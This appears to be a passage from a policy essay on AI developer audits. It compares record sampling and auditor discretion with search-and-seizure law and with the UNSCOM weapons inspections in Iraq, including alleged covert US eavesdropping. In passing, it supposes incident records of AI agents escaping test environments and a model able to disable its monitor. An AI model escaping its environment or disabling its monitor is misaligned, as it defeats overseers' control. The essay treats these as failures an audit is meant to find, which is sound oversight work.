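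Timing can matter as much. A regulator could open an audit the week before a company sells shares, when even a routine announcement would be expensive for the company. When audits are voluntary, the developer chooses the timing, and can invite the auditor after a quiet quarter or just before a riskier model enters training. A fixed calendar removes most of this choice for both. If a regulator audits outside the calendar, it should have to explain why it chose this developer and not others with the same fault.

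An audit programme needs separate checks on its purpose and on its auditors' discretion. A review of purpose, as in Edmond, might expose an official who designed the criteria for an improper reason, but it would miss an auditor with a private aim in a legitimate programme. Strict limits on discretion would restrain that auditor but not the official. Auditors may not even know what the audit is really for, as was suspected of some weapons inspectors in Iraq.

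### An illustration: twenty records among 10,000

An auditor usually has the most freedom in selecting records. Suppose a developer has 10,000 incident records, 20 of which concern its work for a military customer. That work is outside the audit's scope, but somebody would like to know about it. The auditor is allowed to read 200 records.

| How the auditor selects 200 records | Sensitive records the auditor gets |
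|---|---|
| One random draw from all 10,000 | At least one in about 33% of draws |
| Five random draws, of which the auditor keeps one | An 87% chance that at least one of the draws contains a sensitive record |
| 20 random records from each of ten categories, one of which is the military work | All 20 |
| Free choice | As many as the auditor wants, up to all 20 |

In a single random draw, each sensitive record has a 2% chance of selection. An auditor who secretly wanted to read about the military work would therefore find none of the 20 records about 67% of the time (roughly 0.98^20), and more than one only about 6% of the time. If the auditor could choose which records to read, they could find all 20 by searching for the customer's name.

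The random draw also helps the developer detect cheating. An honest draw contains three or more of the 20 records less than 1% of the time, so if a sample contained five, the developer would have good reason to ask how the auditor drew it.

However, an auditor can manipulate a sample that is random in form. The auditor can draw several samples and keep the one that suits, or divide the records into categories before drawing. Categories have a legitimate use, since a plain draw often misses rare kinds of incident. But if one category consists of exactly the 20 military records, drawing 20 records from each category selects all 20. The auditor has then followed a fixed, neutral-looking rule with no discretion, but whoever drew up the categories chose them to capture those records.

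A developer who supplies the sample can hide things just as easily. If it hands over 200 records and calls them random, the absence of all 20 military records is little evidence of manipulation, because a truly random sample would miss them two times out of three. A larger sample is harder to manipulate without detection. A random sample of 3,000 records would miss all 20 less than once in 1,000 times, so an auditor who had learned of the military work in an interview would have good reason to suspect that the developer had chosen which records to include.

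The same arithmetic is a problem if the 20 records are what the audit should find. Suppose they describe agents escaping from their test environments. A random sample of 200 would miss every escape two times out of three, and the auditor would need to read about 1,400 records to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. As with the largest training runs in a neutral inspection plan, the criteria should name a few kinds of record, such as escapes, that the auditor reads in full, and leave the rest to a random draw.

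### If the developer knows the criteria

Fixed criteria also help a developer prepare for the test. The Vermillion police did not search a locked trunk, so a driver who knew their habits could have kept his marijuana there. A developer who knows that the auditor reads every incident in the most serious category has a reason to classify an embarrassing one a category lower. An experienced auditor who can choose what to examine is much harder to prepare for, because a remark in an interview may lead to records that nobody thought to list. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their scope.

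This objection is stronger for audits than for inventories. Rigid rules hardly hinder police who are listing the contents of a car, because the police are not supposed to be looking for anything hidden, whereas auditors often are. The courts' preference for fixed rules is a good starting point for audits, but audit rules should also leave auditors some room to follow a lead.

With random selection, the developer can know how records are chosen without knowing which ones will be. If any of the 10,000 records might come up, staff have to keep all of them in order. To prevent repeated draws, the auditor and the developer could each seal a number in advance, then combine the two to select the sample, so that neither could control it alone. A random draw of records will still miss events that staff never recorded. To find these, an auditor could sample alerts from a monitoring system and check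 that each serious one has an incident record, much as the Hugging Face reviewers traced messages back to transcripts.

The auditor could also open records outside the sample, after first writing down which records they want and how these relate to the audit's stated purpose. Under Bertine, police may not use their discretion in an inventory search on the basis of a suspected crime. This rule needs one change for audits, because suspicion of a safety failure within the scope is the best reason to look further. The auditor should instead avoid departures from the sample that serve some other interest.

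A dishonest auditor can still invent a reason, but writing it down beforehand at least prevents the auditor from fitting it to whatever turned up, which is also one purpose of a warrant. The log also makes repeated abuse easier to spot. Even if each reason looked plausible, a reviewer may notice that 12 of 15 departures led to the same military customer. An independent person should review the log while the audit continues, since a developer who could read it would learn what the auditor suspected.

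Limits on reusing what a search finds would make a hidden aim less rewarding. American inventory law offers little such protection. The police searched Bertine's backpack partly to protect his property, and the state then prosecuted him with what they found. In Edmond, the Court confirmed that officers at a lawful checkpoint may act on what they properly learn there. European competition law is stricter, as Deutsche Bahn showed, and its approach would suit audits better. If an auditor's notes on the military work could not go to a competitor, a prosecutor or another agency, fewer people would have a reason to want them.

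However, nobody can make an official forget what the notes contained, and a tip from an audit could start an investigation that later appears to have begun independently. An absolute ban on reuse would also be dangerous, because an auditor who found plans for an imminent attack should be able to report them even if they were unrelated to the audit. A narrow exception could let auditors report serious threats to life in writing to a named authority.

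The penalty for breaking the criteria should also differ from the one in Wells, where the state lost its evidence. If an auditor breaks the sampling rules and discovers that a model can disable its monitor, the developer should still have to repair the monitor, but a law could bar the state from using the improperly obtained records to seek a fine. That would remove much of the incentive to break the rules without leaving the danger in place.

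## Weapons inspections in Iraq: a lawful mandate and a second purpose

Rules on what inspectors may examine do little to restrain those who supply the staff or equipment for an inspection. The best-known example is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which began work in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that United States intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders and army. American officials confirmed part of this and would not discuss the rest.

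### Access as a condition of the cease-fire

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the sites that Iraq declared and any others that UNSCOM chose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the equivalent task for nuclear weapons. Iraq had far less choice than a company that signs an audit contract, because it had to accept these terms to get a formal cease-fire, and the ban on its exports would end only when the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

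That August, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 707 (1991)* demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles the inspectors wished to see. In September, IAEA inspectors found documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons and refused to give up one set, so Iraq held the inspectors in the site's car park for four days. During the stand-off, according to a chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, the Council's president repeated that the Commission was the "sole judge" of which documents, sites or materials it could inspect. The Commission could therefore decide for itself which records to see, whereas an auditor in Illinois has to argue with the developer about which are "reasonably necessary".

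### Diplomats at the presidential sites

Iraq later tried to keep some places closed. According to the news agency IPS, Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman from 1997, said Iraq had declared eight presidential complexes with more than 1,000 buildings "absolutely off-limits". In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise, which he sent to the Council in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*. The compromise let inspectors enter the eight sites under special procedures, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate concerns" about national security, sovereignty and dignity.

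Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* sets out the inspection procedures. At least two senior diplomats accompanied each team to observe whether everyone followed the agreement in good faith. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA still decided whether and when to enter. The team had to consider any Iraqi objection to entering a particular building, but made its own decision.

The diplomats could have noticed an inspector taking an unusual interest in Saddam Hussein's bodyguards, but they were badly placed to notice the most serious activity that newspapers later alleged, because it involved radio equipment that American technicians had installed about two years earlier under a different programme.

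### Borrowed staff and equipment

UNSCOM started without a regular budget. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), governments lent and paid nearly all its headquarters staff and inspectors. In a UN oral history interview, spokesman Ewen Buchanan recalled British computers, American laboratory equipment, German helicopters and French gas masks. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane, painted in UN colours. From 1996, a 0.8% share of Iraq's oil sales made UNSCOM more financially independent.

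Borrowing staff from governments let UNSCOM get its first team into Iraq within two months, and many countries sent their best experts. Few people have worked on producing biological weapons, and they come from very few states, so UNSCOM would have struggled to find them otherwise. But some of the borrowed staff still answered to their own governments. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who was UNSCOM's first chairman, told *Washington Post* reporter Gellman (1999) that American team leaders had reported their findings directly to Washington in 1991, and said he had stopped the practice.

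### Two eavesdropping operations

Newspaper reports from 1999 describe two operations. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first, code-named Shake the Tree, which was meant to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In March, Gellman reported that the second used UNSCOM's cameras and that the United States had concealed it from both chairmen.

| | Shake the Tree | Camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Commercial radio scanners | Antennas hidden in UNSCOM's relay stations |
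| Messages intercepted | Radio traffic that Iraq used to direct its concealment | Ordinary military traffic between commanders and troops |
| Who received the intercepts | The United States, which gave UNSCOM the relevant part | The United States |
| American government's position | Confirmed | Neither confirmed nor denied |

UNSCOM's cameras eventually covered more than 300 arms installations and research facilities. At first, inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that boosted the signal. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained these stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in them and placed some of the stations near important points in Iraq's military network. That network used narrow microwave beams between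 hilltops, which are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites.

The system's main designer was an American military intelligence engineer. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that its director of operations, the American colonel James Moore, clashed with him repeatedly. Washington eventually recalled Moore. At least two other technicians on loan to run the cameras worked for the CIA's clandestine service. One UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no use for this kind of military traffic. An American official said the United States had wanted its own access to Iraqi communications in case UNSCOM stopped operating as it had.

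### What officials admitted and what is still disputed

RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler telling reporters in January, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspections but called it a byproduct. They denied that the United States and UNSCOM had eavesdropped together as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they said UNSCOM had asked for the interception equipment, and they blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its regime.

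This explains why the intercepts contained both kinds of information, but it also means the United States could predict that listening to a leader's bodyguards to find hidden missiles would reveal information about the leader. In Deutsche Bahn, the EU's highest court refused to treat documents on another subject as a chance find because the inspectors already knew about that subject. A court that applied the same reasoning here might not accept that the information about the leader was a "byproduct" of the search for weapons.

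Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the inspection staff included spies. The *New York Times* of January 7, quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness a Bloody Media Game*, cited American officials as saying that spies had worked undercover on the teams. The same day, a high-ranking official told other reporters that everyone the United States put on UNSCOM had worked for UNSCOM, and that Americans were questioned only afterwards. When Gellman asked about the relay stations, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. A White House spokesman later said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that he would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark.

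Ekéus did not believe the story about the antennas. He said Iraqi counterintelligence agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong there. He knew the system, so his objection is serious. But Gellman reports that UNSCOM's technical staff had detected unexplained bursts of radio signals when U-2 planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and suspected an American operation. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked its American counterpart for an explanation, but got none. Gellman's account is detailed enough that it is probably right in outline, but it relies heavily on unnamed officials and on documents his readers couldn't examine.

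It is also unclear who inside UNSCOM knew. Gellman's sources said the CIA had informed Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both chairmen, so that headquarters would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. According to IPS's *POLITICS-UN* (1999), former inspector Scott Ritter accused the United States of placing spies on inspection teams and claimed that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. Butler reportedly told associates that he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers" if the allegations were true.

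The January reports also said that information from the inspections had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. This claim is less well established, because the administration's public admissions concerned how it collected intelligence, not how it chose targets.

### How the second purpose got in

UNSCOM did pursue its stated purpose. A Security Council panel reported in Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* that UNSCOM had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had concealed until 1995. A judge applying the primary-purpose test that the Supreme Court used for the Indianapolis roadblocks would have found that the camera programme was there to monitor weapons sites. Serving the second purpose did not require anyone to write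 biased criteria, single out a target unfairly or manipulate a sample.

If Gellman is right, the people and equipment that UNSCOM borrowed also served the second purpose. The engineer had a legitimate reason to travel around Iraq with electronics, and the antennas collected messages without any inspector asking for a document. The problem in Shake the Tree was that the United States decided which intercepts were relevant to UNSCOM and kept the others, so UNSCOM couldn't tell what it was missing or what the withheld intercepts were for.

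Iraq agreed to relay stations that carried video. Under the reasoning in Jimeno, where the stated object of a search determines its scope, that consent would not cover antennas for listening to the army. But Iraq didn't know about the antennas, so it could hardly object to them. A technical check would have been more useful than a limit on consent. UNSCOM could have compared each station with an approved parts list, asked why it had to stand on a particular hill, and had engineers from another country maintain it. Amorim's panel later recommended specifications for all monitoring equipment and independent procurement of new technology.

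### Nearly four years without inspections

Iraq banned the inspections in August 1998 and stopped the monitoring in October. UNSCOM and IAEA staff left on December 16, just before the American and British air strikes. The newspaper reports did not end the inspections, but they made it harder for inspectors to return, because they supported Iraq's complaint that UNSCOM cared more about intelligence than disarmament. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. American officials told Gellman that they had considered this risk beforehand but thought discovery was unlikely.

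In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999). UNMOVIC did not begin inspections in Iraq until November 27, 2002, and it later concluded that Iraq had worked on forbidden missiles while the inspectors were away. The spying reports were only one cause of the long gap in inspections, since Iraq also wanted an end to sanctions and the Council was divided.

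### What UNMOVIC changed

Amorim's panel had recommended that the UN employ more of the inspectors itself and limit its use of staff whom governments lent for free. It also wanted the relationship with intelligence providers to be "one-way only". Governments could give the inspectors information and discuss it to clear up questions, but would not receive intelligence in return. The panel added that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions. Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* links the advice on staff and purpose to the spying reports.

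UNMOVIC employed its inspectors on UN contracts and recruited them from a roster of trained specialists from more than 50 countries. It bought most of its equipment, as well as commercial satellite images, which had improved greatly since 1991. It kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and still borrowed surveillance aircraft and a few specialists, such as medical and communications staff.

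A UN contract gives the inspection body more control over its staff, although a spy could still sign one. A government could not have recalled a UN employee as easily as Washington recalled Moore. The one-way rule appears to exclude an arrangement like Shake the Tree, in which a government keeps whatever it doesn't pass on. The rule would not reveal a hidden antenna, so it also mattered who bought and checked the equipment.

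Control of the data remained imperfect. Both commissions used encryption that a member state had helped to provide, and UNMOVIC admits that some countries could have broken it. The priority was to stop Iraq from reading messages. Some documents were lost, misplaced or stolen, and because neither commission kept a complete register of its material, it is hard to know what is missing or who has it.

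UNMOVIC was independent and still had access to Iraqi sites. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, before it stopped in March 2003 on the eve of war. Iraq's cooperation was probably due more to the American forces gathering in the region than to UNMOVIC's staffing rules.

### Whose staff, whose devices and who keeps the data

A developer could agree to fair audit criteria and still expose its secrets to a third party. For example, an auditor might use an AI tool to summarise the developer's incident records. If a rival developer runs that tool on its own servers, the rival receives the records, even though the auditor asked only for documents within scope. The contract should specify which tools the auditor may use, where they run, who may keep copies and when those copies must be deleted.

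An auditor who works on the developer's laptops or with its model may reveal what they suspect, and the developer's logs could reveal it too. Using a computer that an independent party has checked would help protect both sides.

An audit team that borrows an expert from a government agency or a consultancy should know who pays that person, who can recall them, and whom they will brief afterwards. The company may also want a say in who joins the team, as OpenAI has over Transluce's staff and as Iraq claimed when it temporarily barred American inspectors. An independent person could hear the company's objections to individual team members, which would protect its secrets without letting it choose its own auditors.

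Other features of the Iraqi case don't apply to companies. UNSCOM worked in a defeated country under the threat of force. It had the power to go anywhere, which UNMOVIC considers an unlikely blueprint for future inspections. A company that invites an auditor can negotiate the terms, end the contract and sue over a breach. Few rivals or consultancies could mount a covert operation like the one Gellman describes, although a government that wanted a frontier model's secrets might.

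James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, told Gellman that Iraq was "a unique case" because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. He had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and the distinction offers little reassurance about voluntary audits, because Iraq faced sanctions and air strikes when it shut the inspectors out, whereas a company that discovered a hidden purpose could decline the next audit. A company with something to hide could also claim to suspect a hidden purpose. That claim would be easier to test if the auditor had recorded who employed each team member, what equipment they used and where every copy of the data went.
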